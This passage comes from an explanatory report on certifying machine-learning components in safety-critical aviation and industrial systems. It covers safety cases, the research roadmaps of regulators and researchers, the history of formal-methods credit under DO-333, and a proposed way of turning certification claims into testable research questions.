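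GE used a tiny published network that researchers had already trained on flight-simulator pictures reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, along with their data. The 179,327 training pictures all show one runway from a simulated camera on the right wing. The network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the daytime conditions, even though the training set included night pictures. The network is adequate for working out an argument, but nobody should expect it to meet Level A.

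#### Premises and evidence

The team makes one argument for each property, and each argument rests on premises that engineers have to support separately. Paul and colleagues leave that evidence to the engineers of a particular product and don't supply it premise by premise for the runway system. An earlier phase of the project gives a better idea of what they might accept. There, the team wrote similar arguments for a Level D battery monitor and proposed evidence for each premise that it considered applicable. The table groups those earlier premises, with the last one as the team revised it for the runway system:

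| Property | What engineers must show | Evidence proposed for the battery monitor | Difficulty for the runway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover the stakeholders' needs and can be verified | Reviews of the requirements and test plan | The published requirement sets no accuracy for the angle |
| Intent | The development data contain no malicious or incorrect examples | None, since the team judged this unnecessary at Level D | Level A would need a check of the whole data set |
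| Intent and Correctness | The component handles abnormal inputs | Design review and robustness tests | Nobody has a good definition of an abnormal runway picture |
| Correctness | The developers trained the model on the intended data | None, for the same reason | Level A would need records of the training |
| Correctness | The final test data represent the operating conditions | Review of the data | One simulated runway can't represent them |
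| Correctness | The component meets its requirements on those data | Test results | A test without a required accuracy has no pass mark |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition | Review of the assessment | Nobody can prove that the list is complete |
| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on later equipment deal with each one | Review of the requirements | Much depends on comparing three networks |

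Even at Level D, the evidence may not have been enough. Paul and colleagues say the earlier study showed that their approach was viable, but Daw and Holloway report that the battery monitor's Intent and Correctness could not be fully demonstrated because of doubts about whether the data were representative. They also report that Innocuity was established, which is hard to reconcile with the other findings because the GE team's Innocuity argument for the monitor assumed Correctness.

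Innocuity is the hardest property to establish for a neural network, because a reviewer can't find an unwanted function by inspecting the weights. The GE team therefore argues by contradiction: if engineers have identified and dealt with every dangerous behaviour, no leftover part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the list of dangerous behaviours being complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for a system that operates in the real world, and they describe their list as only representative.

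#### The conventional parts

The argument covers only the input filter and the network. The applicant would certify the cameras, the picture processing, the flight management system and the autopilot separately, using existing standards or the same three properties. This keeps the new argument small but makes it depend on the other components. For example, if the cameras prepared pictures differently in flight than in testing, the test results might not apply.

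The dependence is greatest when a network gives a wrong answer to a normal picture, because the filter lets the picture through and the network can't detect its own error. The GE team therefore also required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The requirement doesn't include a cycle length, so ten cycles might take one second. If cycles came once a second, like the training pictures, ten would take ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft rolling at a steady 50 m/s with its nose 3 degrees off the runway's direction would move about 26 metres sideways, enough to take it from the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway past the edge.

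A more serious problem is that the networks may all make the same mistake. An old painted line beside the real centreline could mislead all three, and the system would then announce nothing. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) warns that redundancy may not be the best remedy for AI, because AI can fail in unconventional ways. Paul and colleagues say they chose redundancy as a simple illustration and that other solutions exist. In the version with no human, the announcement also needs to trigger an automatic action, and an aircraft that has already landed has few options.

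#### What remains unproven

Paul and colleagues say several difficult questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate their arguments. They don't know how to define abnormal inputs well enough to design the filter, how to test efficiently whether a data set is representative, or how to detect the network's failures reliably in operation. They also ask how engineers could assign a network a failure probability, as they do for conventional sensors. Without that probability, the team can't complete the calculation that a Level A function needs.

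The study is useful because it shows exactly where this missing evidence would go. It doesn't bring a Level A network close to approval.

### What can go wrong with a safety case

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, whereas a hazard analyst starts by asking how the system could hurt someone. The engineers writing the case may also have spent years on the product and have a delivery date to meet.

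The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of bureaucratic exercise "paper safety".

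The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also thin. Industries usually adopt them together with other reforms, and serious accidents are too rare for an easy comparison. Airliners became extremely safe while their software developers mostly followed standards that didn't require a written safety argument. Long use in dangerous industries shows that safety cases are practical, but it is only weak evidence of how many accidents they prevented.

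Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has run controlled trials of the conventional standards either. Those standards also aren't enough for a learned component, so the realistic choice is whether to write the safety argument down for others to criticize or leave them to guess what it is.

### Making the argument easier to attack

Independent assessment helps counter confirmation bias, because an assessor who didn't build the system, and whose pay doesn't depend on its approval, can look for defeaters that its developers would rather not find. Independence on paper isn't enough, however. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised its work as well. An assessor also needs the time, competence and authority to reject the case.

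Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires safety case authors to record defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, and resolve them until no known doubt remains that could change the decision. Paul and colleagues report that another team has used defeaters to examine Overarching Properties arguments for three machine learning systems.

In Assurance 2.0, assessors also consider how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a good network would pass a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. An assessor who was 50% confident that the network was good should be only 52% confident after it passes. If a dangerous network would pass just 5% of the time, the assessor's confidence should rise to 95%. Asking what the test would have shown if the claim were false directly guards against collecting only evidence that favours the claim.

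Explicit confidence figures are also useful because they show how small doubts about individual premises can add up to an unconvincing case. The battery monitor's general argument had 11 premises. If engineers were 95% confident in each and the doubts were independent, they could be only 57% confident that all 11 were true. In the worst case, where no two premises would be false together, the figure is 45%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, they would need more than 99.5% in every premise. Many of these figures would be opinions, so an assessor shouldn't treat the total as a measured probability.

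Software can help with some of the checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes automated checks for inconsistent claims, missing elements and the misuse of "theories", which are pre-approved arguments that developers can reuse in Assurance 2.0. Such checks could detect a dry-runway argument applied to a wet runway, but would be much less likely to detect a hazard that nobody had written down.

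### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Since 2024, researchers and developers have adapted safety cases to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute researches safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. A common argument is that a model is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous abilities, such as carrying out new kinds of cyberattack.

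Feakins and colleagues, two of whom work in safety assurance at York, argue that this approach omits much of the method behind conventional safety cases. A conventional safety case begins with hazards and records the decisions that reduced them, from early design until the product is retired. Many frontier cases begin with a finished model and rely on whether anyone can find a problem with it. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in showing that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that connects a claim directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They concede that some later work discusses the development stages, though only briefly.

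Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional method alone doesn't fit these models well enough, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. A supplier may also change a model without telling the company that built a product around it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model might change without notice, which is a strong reason to maintain the safety case throughout the product's life, as Feakins and colleagues want. If the port's crane used a supplier's language model to interpret spoken commands, its safety case would have to name the exact version. The port would also need either a contract that kept that version unchanged or a way to stop using the model after any change until someone had reassessed it.

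## What the published research roadmaps ask for

The landing aid's team can collect data from more landing approaches or narrow the aid's operating domain, but it can't be expected to solve general problems such as how to define an abnormal picture or verify a full-size vision network. Regulators, companies and researchers have published roadmaps for that work. The roadmaps largely agree on what is missing but differ on what to do first, and few include a way to judge whether the work has succeeded.

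### Who wrote the roadmaps, and for whom

One of the earliest roadmaps came from aviation. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) presents the results of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), whose participants included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The project team found a great deal of literature on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. EASA's Roadmap 2.0 (2023) and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) set out for manufacturers how each authority intends to proceed.

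Researchers wrote other roadmaps, partly to attract funding. The *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) by SafeTRANS, a German transport-safety network, began as a proposal to the German research ministry. It combines the priorities of companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen with those of academics in AI and formal methods. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and others. The participant list includes no aircraft or car maker and no safety regulator, which may be why the workshop produced many ideas about learning algorithms and few about getting a product approved. In France, the DEEL project's white paper on machine learning in certified systems (2021) examines whether better-chosen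 techniques or new certification practices could remove the obstacles to certification.

The National Academies wrote for policymakers, industry and funders, and looked at automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, made a narrower proposal in March 2026, calling for public funding of neuro-symbolic AI.

The table compares the six broadest programmes.

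| Roadmap | Borrowed from conventional engineering | AI techniques it counts on | What comes first | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Requirements, fault detection, extra sensors | Calibrated uncertainty, novelty detection, causal learning | Ten gaps, unranked | None |
| FAA | Existing rules and assurance levels | Models that stay fixed in service | Low-criticality functions | 11 dated tasks, the last due by mid-2026 |
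| EASA | Existing certification, with learning assurance added | Supervised learning, explainability | AI that assists people | First approvals around 2025 |
| SafeTRANS | Safety cases, division of safety targets | Robust training, neuro-symbolic AI, explanation | 47 challenges, scored by relevance to industry | None |
| Redman and colleagues | Safety assessment, independent monitors | Fixed neural networks, interpretability | Two worked examples | None |
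| *Science of Safe AI* | Formal methods, run-time monitoring | Safer training, neuro-symbolic programming | Safety as a design objective | None |

### A new discipline and ten research gaps

The National Academies' main finding is that putting machine learning into physical systems safely "requires a new engineering discipline". Machine learning researchers usually start with an existing data set and try to improve a component's accuracy on it, whereas safety engineers start with a system and the harm it could do, and use these to determine what each component must achieve. The Academies want machine learning researchers to adopt this wider view, and safety engineers to accept components that developers specify with data and that will always make some errors.

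Converting the landing aid network's errors per frame into failures per flight hour takes knowledge of both machine learning and safety engineering. The Academies recommend graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety, security and human-machine cooperation. Those courses will take years to produce experienced engineers, but a company can put specialists from both fields on one team now, as AVSI did.

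The Academies then identify ten research gaps:

| Gap | What would fill it |
|---|---|
| 1. Data requirements | Tools that show how a data set varies, compare this with the operating domain and plan what to collect next |
| 2. Benchmarks | Public data sets divided into scenarios, with the severity of harm possible in each |
| 3. Learning algorithms | Training methods, with supporting theory, that keep risk low when the mix of scenarios changes |
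| 4. Misleading cues | Practical ways to stop a model relying on coincidences in its data, or at least to detect this |
| 5. Explanation | Methods that trace an answer to parts of the input or to training examples without much manual work |
| 6. Complex uncertainty | A general way to express doubt about shapes, paths and other complicated predictions |
| 7. Calibration | A general way to make those expressions of doubt match the errors that occur |
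| 8. Verification | Proofs for larger networks, and new approaches that go beyond scaling up |
| 9. Evaluation in use | Tests of the whole system in its surroundings, from development through operation |
| 10. Metrics | Measures and limits for particular tasks and scenarios, in place of general accuracy scores |

Success is described most clearly for the second gap. The National Academies want each benchmark to include a range of possible scenario mixes, and to require a model to keep its risk below a limit for every one of them. Consider a landing network that makes errors only when the sun is low and the runway is wet, and that just meets its limit of 1 error in 10,000 approaches on average. It would fail such a benchmark because its error rate is 20 times the limit at the rainy airport with the west-facing runway. An ordinary benchmark would measure only the average for whatever mix of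 scenarios its data happened to contain.

The third gap is harder to reconcile with certification. A single model trained for every possible mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly, so the Academies suggest combining robust training with adaptation in real time. But aviation authorities want components that stay fixed after approval. The Academies mention switching between several models as one compromise. An authority could assess the models and the switching rule if they were all fixed and tested in advance, though the team would also have to show that the system recognises the conditions correctly.

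The fourth gap covers networks that are right for the wrong reason, such as one that recognises a runway by the hangar beside it. If developers suspect this, they can add pictures without the hangar. Methods for learning true causes often need controlled experiments, which change one thing and keep everything else the same. These are easy to run in a simulator but not at a real airport, where developers can't move the hangar for a test flight.

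Gaps 6 and 7 exist because the usual ways of expressing uncertainty suit simple answers, but a car may need to predict the paths of several pedestrians at once. A common shortcut is to describe the prediction with a bell curve, which the Academies say often fits poorly. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might wait or walk straight across. A bell curve centred between the two would give the highest probability to stopping halfway, which the pedestrian is unlikely to do.

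For the ninth gap, the Academies distinguish reliability in expected conditions, robustness when conditions are slightly worse, and resilience, which is the ability to cope with or recover from something unexpected. Researchers have mostly measured the reliability of isolated models, have recently begun to measure robustness, and have largely ignored resilience. The Academies also found little published work on testing complete systems after development.

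The Academies' list has two weaknesses as a research programme. It doesn't rank the gaps or say how much progress would be enough. Most of the gaps also concern the component and its data, even though the Academies emphasise that engineers must build safe systems from imperfect components. None of the ten gaps covers how to show that a component and its monitor fail independently, although the landing aid's whole failure budget depends on that independence.

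### Existing rules first

The FAA's first principle is to use existing aviation rules and methods except where they prove inadequate. The agency considers it appropriate to fit AI into aviation's way of working. It divides the problem into two steps. The first is to assure the trained model, a mathematical function that needs new assurance methods. The second is to assure the conventional software or hardware that runs the model, for which developers can mostly use existing methods.

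The agency also tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. AI can perform autopilot functions, for instance, but it can't be a copilot. This is because people who talk about AI as a colleague may forget that its designer is responsible for how it behaves. Pilots may also expect it to fail in the ways a person would.

Above all, the FAA wants to proceed in small steps. It wants companies to begin with functions whose failure does little harm, or with small drones and experimental aircraft, for which society accepts more risk. The agency sets requirements separately for each project and plans to turn what it learns into general guidance. It gives lower priority to systems that keep learning in service and expects work on assuring them to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

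EASA similarly plans to move from AI that assists people towards AI that needs less supervision. AVSI had already concluded in 2020 that the first learned components on commercial aircraft would be trained in advance and would not learn in service.

The gradual approach gives authorities and companies practice with real applications at little risk, but it may not produce the evidence that the next level requires. The agreement on Collins Aerospace's Level D altitude function left the coverage problem unsolved, and more agreements at that level wouldn't solve it either. The FAA lists the step from low-criticality advice to safety-critical systems as a separate research topic, which suggests that it doesn't expect experience alone to be enough.

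### Improve the component or contain it

The National Academies say that developers must redesign learned components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain, and that designers must still plan for errors. This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't help a funder who can afford only one programme choose between these two goals.

Redman and colleagues were more optimistic about containment. They concluded that a simple monitoring architecture could keep a system adequately safe if the monitor could detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. The main limit they saw was that manufacturers often want machine learning for functions that conventional technology can't perform, so a conventional monitor may be unable to check the result. If an autopilot uses a network to classify obstacles, for example, the monitor may only be able to check that the aircraft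 keeps a safe distance from them.

They add that deciding what to do after an alarm gets less research than it deserves, apparently because the answer differs for each application. A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, restart and wait for instructions, but an aircraft close to the ground can't.

The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. In the chemical plant, full cooling keeps the reactor safe but ruins the yield, so the learned optimiser is worth having. For the landing aid, a conventional backup that could always find the runway would make the network largely unnecessary. Containment is therefore more worth pursuing for controllers and optimisers than for perception, where a safe alternative may not exist.

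SafeTRANS asks how independent a learned backup component is if developers train it on data from the system it is supposed to back up. The Academies' ten gaps don't cover this question. SafeTRANS calls for statistical methods to measure that independence. Simple counting won't be enough, since it would take about 30 million approaches for the landing aid.

The participants in the NSF workshop give priority to the component. They want developers to make safety a main objective, alongside accuracy, when designing learning algorithms. *Science of Safe AI* argues that governments should pay for this research because companies find it difficult to make money from safety. That may be true of many consumer products, but it is less convincing for aircraft, since a manufacturer can't sell an airliner that it can't certify. A stronger argument for public funding in aviation is that a general method,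 once published, would help every manufacturer, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it.

### Scale up verification or change the models

The Academies want research on scaling up proofs and on alternatives to proof. They describe three obstacles to scaling. Even a small network can be intractable to verify unless its developers trained it with verification in mind. For medium-sized networks, the computation can grow exponentially as the tool splits the problem into more cases. The largest networks also need more memory than current tools can easily manage. The Academies don't consider it feasible to extend existing methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

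SafeTRANS suggests that robustness proofs concentrate on inputs that are likely to occur and on errors that could cause harm. Most such proofs cover every small change to the pixels, however unlikely, and treat all wrong answers as equally harmful, although mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may matter much less than missing the pedestrian. The narrower focus would connect proofs more directly to the hazard analysis, but the team would need reliable figures for how often each condition occurs, which reintroduces the uncertainty that a worst-case proof avoids. SafeTRANS also calls for new kinds of networks that are easier to certify from the start.

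The NSF workshop participants pointed out that probabilistic guarantees are more practical for complex systems but can miss rare events. They also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. A car that brakes hard for every shadow is an example.

Neuro-symbolic AI is a more radical alternative. SafeTRANS and the workshop participants list it among several promising directions, while the New Lines Institute would make it a priority for public spending. SafeTRANS offers an argument that supports the institute's position, citing a 2021 estimate that the computing needed to improve a learned model has grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement. At that rate, halving the error rate would take at least 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing, and reducing the landing network's errors from 1 in 1,000 approaches to 1 in 10,000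 would take at least a billion times as much. The estimate is old and unsuitable for budgeting, but it shows why adding known physics or rules might take less computing than adding data.

The approach has a serious limit, however, because the landing aid's geometry check still depends on a network to find the runway's corners. Engineers still have to test that network, monitor it and estimate its uncertainty. Combining the two parts also raises new problems, such as how to guarantee that a model obeys physical laws that engineers know only partly, which SafeTRANS considers an open question. Neuro-symbolic AI deserves a share of the money, particularly for control and diagnosis, where engineers already know much of the physics, but spending most of the budget on it would leave the hardest part of perception unsolved.

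Several of these groups think large language models could be useful as development tools. The National Academies note that these models can translate written requirements into formal specifications, and the FAA wants research on using them to trace requirements and review safety documents. A mistake in that work is easier to contain than one in flight, provided someone checks the output independently.

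### Common rules or separate ones

The FAA wants to keep AI within aviation's own rules, while SafeTRANS planned one programme for cars, trains, energy, factories and medicine. The National Academies conclude that standards bodies must harmonise cross-industry AI standards with each industry's safety standards.

One difficulty is that the FAA generally works with a manufacturer from early in development, whereas NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, more often becomes involved near the end. A common rule requiring approval of the test data before training would fit the FAA's process but not NHTSA's. The Academies also want manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it enters broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. Aircraft makers already do this, but it would be a much larger change for American carmakers.

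SafeTRANS found that safety arguments for machine learning are similar across industries, although people have trouble agreeing on how strong each argument is. This suggests that researchers can develop one shared method for calibrating uncertainty or checking a data set, while the authorities for cars, trains and aircraft each set their own limit on acceptable risk.

Sector rules can also be more stable than national AI policy. The FAA placed its roadmap within the national AI policy set out in a 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. The aviation rules that the FAA's approach mainly depends on stayed in place.

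### How the roadmaps set priorities

SafeTRANS made the most systematic attempt to rank its challenges. Each company scores its industrial problems from 1 to 10, and SafeTRANS rates how much each academic challenge would contribute to solving them, from 0 to 1. This should give each company its own list of priorities. In the published example, which covers the problem of demonstrating system safety, 43 of the 47 academic challenges get the highest rating and the other four get 0.5. These ratings would be almost no help to a funder choosing five projects. System safety is the broadest problem on the list, so the ratings may differ more for narrower problems.

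AVSI's plan was smaller but easier to act on. Redman and colleagues proposed working through two complete examples, one in which a model estimates a number and one in which it chooses a category. For each, researchers would study the training data, specification, verification, simulation and use of the Overarching Properties, so even a failed example would show which step had failed.

### What happened to the dates

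EASA expected the first approvals around 2025. Its detailed rules on AI trustworthiness are still a proposal, so any approval in the meantime would have to rely on guidance and on requirements agreed for that project.

The target date for the aviation standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, has slipped from June to December 2026. If the committee meets the new date, it will publish the first issue seven years after it was formed. The delay also affects the FAA and its applicants, who were counting on an industry standard. The FAA had avoided giving a date for it.

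The FAA's roadmap has 21 planned activities. Four are continuous, six have no date, and the other eleven had deadlines that have all passed. The undated ones include the two things applicants need most, formal guidance on how to comply and industry standards. Most of the activities with deadlines are documents, training or assessments. The assessment of numerical methods, for example, was due by June 2026, and the FAA could have met that deadline by concluding that none of the methods worked. Managers can use such deadlines to track the work, but meeting them doesn't show that the research has made learned components easier to certify.

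The FAA also suggested in July 2024 that internationally agreed methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between mid-2027 and mid-2029. That now looks optimistic, because the FAA-sponsored runway-alignment study left basic questions about abnormal inputs and failure detection open in July 2026, and the first issue of the aviation standard will go no higher than Level C. Even if research speeds up, authorities would still have to agree on the results and write them into guidance.

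SafeTRANS submitted its proposal for a joint German research centre in December 2021. The centre was still only planned when SafeTRANS published a slightly modified version of the proposal two years later.

AVSI set no dates for its tasks, but others have since taken up some of them. For example, researchers have applied the Overarching Properties to AI. The authorities have begun with fixed models, as AVSI predicted. Another task was to work out how to specify the "unspecifiable", such as recognising a pedestrian, but six years later nobody has a general answer.

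## Drawing up a research agenda from the missing evidence

Most of the roadmaps start from techniques or broad problems. A funder who wants research to change what authorities certify can instead start from the claims an authority has to accept and work back to the experiments that would support them. Formal verification has already gone from research to certification credit in conventional avionics software, and its history shows what a research agenda needs besides a good technique.

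### How proof earned certification credit

In 1969, C.A.R. Hoare introduced the idea behind program contracts, which state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Thirty years later, *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) reported an industrial experiment with Caveat, a tool that helps engineers prove properties of C programs. Airbus began using Caveat in product development in 2002 and has relied on it for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350.

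Airbus calls the method unit proof because it replaces unit testing, in which testers run each small routine on selected inputs. An engineer writes the routine's requirement as a contract, a programmer writes the code, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every input. For the train doors, the contract might say that if the routine unlocks the doors, the speed is zero and the beacon reports a platform. If a programmer left in the service-key shortcut, the proof would fail. But if the contract said only that the doors unlock when the speed is zero and the beacon reports a platform, the proof would succeed with or without the shortcut. Airbus therefore also had to convince the authorities that its set of properties was complete. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that it did so with a mixture of proofs and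 reviews.

Airbus also uses abstract interpretation, which calculates a safe approximation of everything a program could do. Suppose a task needs 200 bytes of memory and then calls one of two routines, which need 300 and 500 bytes. The analysis gives an upper bound of 700 bytes. If the task never calls the larger routine, that figure is too high, but it can't be too low. The tool Stackanalyzer bounds memory use this way, and aiT bounds running time. Interval bounds on a neural network's output use the same idea.

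DO-178B, the standard at the time, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and applicants had to persuade the certification authority to accept them. Joyce (2011) writes in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that this was apparently "not a trivial matter" for the A380. Airbus had good commercial reasons to persist. Moy and Ledinot (2013) say in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, and that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly during maintenance.

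In 2005, the committee revising the standard decided to set up a group on formal methods, with members from Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins, NASA, the FAA and EASA. The group's supplement, DO-333, appeared with DO-178C in late 2011. Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 documents Airbus's use of Caveat. Official guidance came twelve years after the published experiment, even though the theory was already old and the software had written requirements.

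### What the technique needed besides itself

The supplement requires an argument that the method of analysis is sound. The formal model must also be conservative, so that anything engineers prove about the model is true of the real system. In Joyce's example, a power switch has three inputs. If the engineers' model omits an input that can turn the power on, they can prove that the power stays off even though the real switch can turn it on. Similarly, if an image generator can't produce snow, a proof about its runway pictures may not hold for snowy runways.

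Engineers also needed qualified tools, whose output an authority could accept as evidence. DO-178B distinguished development tools, which can introduce an error into the product, from verification tools, which can miss an error but cannot introduce one. Caveat, aiT and Stackanalyzer qualified as verification tools after tests on representative cases. Because Caveat analyses source code and the aircraft runs compiled code, Airbus also had to check that compilation preserved the proved properties.

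The pilot projects gave the authorities something specific to judge, and the guidance text saved later applicants from having to negotiate from the beginning. Its most useful part may be the four activities that replace structural coverage when a team relies on proof. Moy and Ledinot describe them as follows:

- Prove every requirement, and justify every assumption in the proofs.
- Check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition.
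- Check that outputs depend only on the inputs they are supposed to depend on.
- Review the code for anything that no requirement explains.

The third activity would expose the service key, because the doors would depend on an input that no requirement mentions. It would find nothing in the landing network, since every output may legitimately depend on every pixel. The second activity needs a rule that gives the right answer for every picture, and the fourth needs code that a reviewer can match to a requirement. A proof about a perception network therefore can't simply be given the same credit that DO-333 gives to proofs about conventional code.

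The supplement left questions open even for conventional code. Joyce asked what evidence of soundness an authority should accept, and the group found no practical way to measure coverage when a team uses proofs for part of a component and tests for the rest. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the agency commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to write worked examples because it expected applicants to need more guidance.

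### From a claim to a research question

The same history suggests a procedure for learned components:

1. Write down a claim that the certifier has to accept.
2. Name the conventional method that supports this claim in a system without AI.
3. Find the assumption in that method which the learned component breaks.
4. Name an AI technique that could restore the assumption or replace it.
5. State what the technique can't yet do as a question, with a test that would settle it.

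Sometimes the procedure shows that no research is needed. If a network replaces a known fuel calculation, the old specification still applies, and step 3 may reveal nothing broken. If step 4 turns up no promising technique, changing the design may be better than waiting for one. The landing aid's team could restrict the aid to the three minutes in which inertial navigation is still accurate enough to distinguish the runway from the taxiway.

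Most agendas become vague at step 5, with questions such as "How can we make perception robust?" that no result could settle. A more useful question is "Can a detector catch 90% of the landing network's errors in real fog while rejecting at most 2% of good approaches?", because answering it would end the project and someone other than the developer can check the answer.

Many of the tests below use planted faults, which testers create so that they know the right answer. As with the landing aid's detector, if a method finds all 29 independent faults in a set, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such faults. The method must also accept some faultless examples, because otherwise a tool that rejected everything would pass the test. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would set them from its own hazard analysis.

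For the landing aid, the procedure gives:

| Claim | Conventional support | Assumption that fails | Technique that could help | Question and test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements say what the network must do | Review against the hazard analysis | Someone can define the right answer in terms of the inputs | Operating domain stated as measurable picture conditions | Can engineers derive picture limits from weather limits? Two separate teams agree on 950 of 1,000 borderline approaches. |
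| The data cover the operating domain | Tests for every requirement | The requirements name every case that matters | Measures of which conditions the data contain | Can a tool find what is missing? It names the condition that testers removed from each of 29 data sets. |
| The network has no unintended function | Tracing and structural coverage | Extra functions appear as extra code | Analysis of the network's internal features | Can a method find a hidden function? It finds all 29 planted ones and clears 29 clean networks. |
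| The network is wrong in at most 1 approach in 10,000 | Failure records of identical parts | The failure rate doesn't depend on the scene | Importance sampling in a simulator | Which errors does the simulator miss? Its error forecasts hold in ten real conditions that nobody used to build it. |
| The aid withholds doubtful estimates | Tests beyond each input's limits | Every input has a valid range | Novelty detectors and consistency checks | Does detection work in real fog? It catches 90% of errors and rejects at most 2% of good approaches. |
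| The monitor and the network fail independently | Separate power, wiring and designs | Engineers can list everything the two share | Different sensors and separately collected data | Can anyone bound shared failures without 30 million approaches? The bound holds for 29 simulated pairs whose true rate the testers know. |

For the second table, suppose the chemical plant's operators train the optimiser by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The optimiser then adjusts the real reactor's temperature, and a guard applies full cooling if the temperature reaches 189 °C.

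| Claim | Conventional support | Assumption that fails | Technique that could help | Question and test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward reflects what the plant needs | Review of written requirements | The requirements state what the controller does | Search for dangerous behaviour that earns a high reward | Can a search find loopholes? It finds all 29 that testers planted. |
| The policy alone keeps the reactor below 200 °C | Stability analysis | The control law is a short equation | Reachability analysis or a verified Lyapunov function | Do proofs scale to a real plant? A tool proves the limit for 12 state variables, with sensor errors, in a day. |
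| The simulator matches the plant | Comparison with plant records | The controller stays near the recorded settings | Bounds on the simulator's error | Is the simulator right at new settings? Forecasts stay within 2 °C during a month of supervised trials. |
| Full cooling always works in time | Worst-case analysis of the cooling | Nothing steers the plant towards an overlooked case | Recoverable sets or control barrier functions | Can anything defeat the guard? A second agent, rewarded for overheating the simulated reactor, fails in a million attempts. |
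| The trip system has to act at most once in ten years | Records of past demands | The same controller produced those records | Simulation focused on rare events | Can the team avoid a 30-year trial? Its forecast for milder events, about one a week, is within 50% after a year. |
| A retrained policy is as safe as the old one | Tests of the changed parts | A change affects only the parts that depend on it | Proofs or simulations that compare versions | Can a method spot a worse version? It rejects all 29 that testers made worse and accepts 29 good ones. |

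The second table depends heavily on the architecture. If full cooling is shown to always work in time, the plant no longer needs a proof that the policy alone is safe, and the effect of a badly chosen reward is mainly a lower yield. The guard could still trigger too often, and it depends on an accurate model of the cooling. The landing aid has no equally simple guard, so fewer of its claims can be dropped.

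### Ranking the gaps

A funder can compare the gaps by how much risk they leave uncontrolled, how tractable they are, and how many sectors could use the answer. Ranks may work better than scores here, because the scores in SafeTRANS's published example barely separated its challenges. This is one possible order:

| Rank | Gap | What an answer would support | Tractability | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
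| 1 | What the simulator gets wrong | Claims about rare errors and most learned controllers | Moderate, but each simulator needs its own trials | Every sector |
| 2 | Failures shared with the monitor | Credit for containing a weak component | Moderate, given a credible simulator | Every sector |
| 3 | Conditions missing from the data | Any claim based on a data set | Good, since testers can remove data cheaply | Every sector, especially medicine and transport |
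| 4 | Inputs the network can't handle | Withholding answers safely | Low, since nobody can list every abnormal picture | Mostly perception |
| 5 | Proofs for larger control systems | Controllers without a simple guard | Good, since tools already handle six variables | Aviation, energy and process industries |
| 6 | Hidden functions in a network | A replacement for structural coverage | Low | Every sector |

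Shared failures matter most to the landing aid's risk, since a 1% overlap between the network's errors and the monitor's makes dangerous guidance eleven times as frequent. The simulator still comes first because nobody can observe enough shared failures in flight to count them. Hidden functions are important but come last, because no technique is close to finding them reliably and an independent guard can limit the harm. A company that builds only controllers could reasonably put proofs first.

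### EASA's attempt: MLEAP

EASA's research project on machine learning approval came close to following this procedure. It started from objectives in the agency's guidance and looked for practical ways to meet them. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, the contract ran from May 2022 to May 2024 and had a budget of €1,457,400. Airbus Protect led the work with LNE, a French testing laboratory, and Numalis, a maker of verification software.

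The team tried out methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and giving collision-avoidance advice with ACAS Xu. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, report mixed results:

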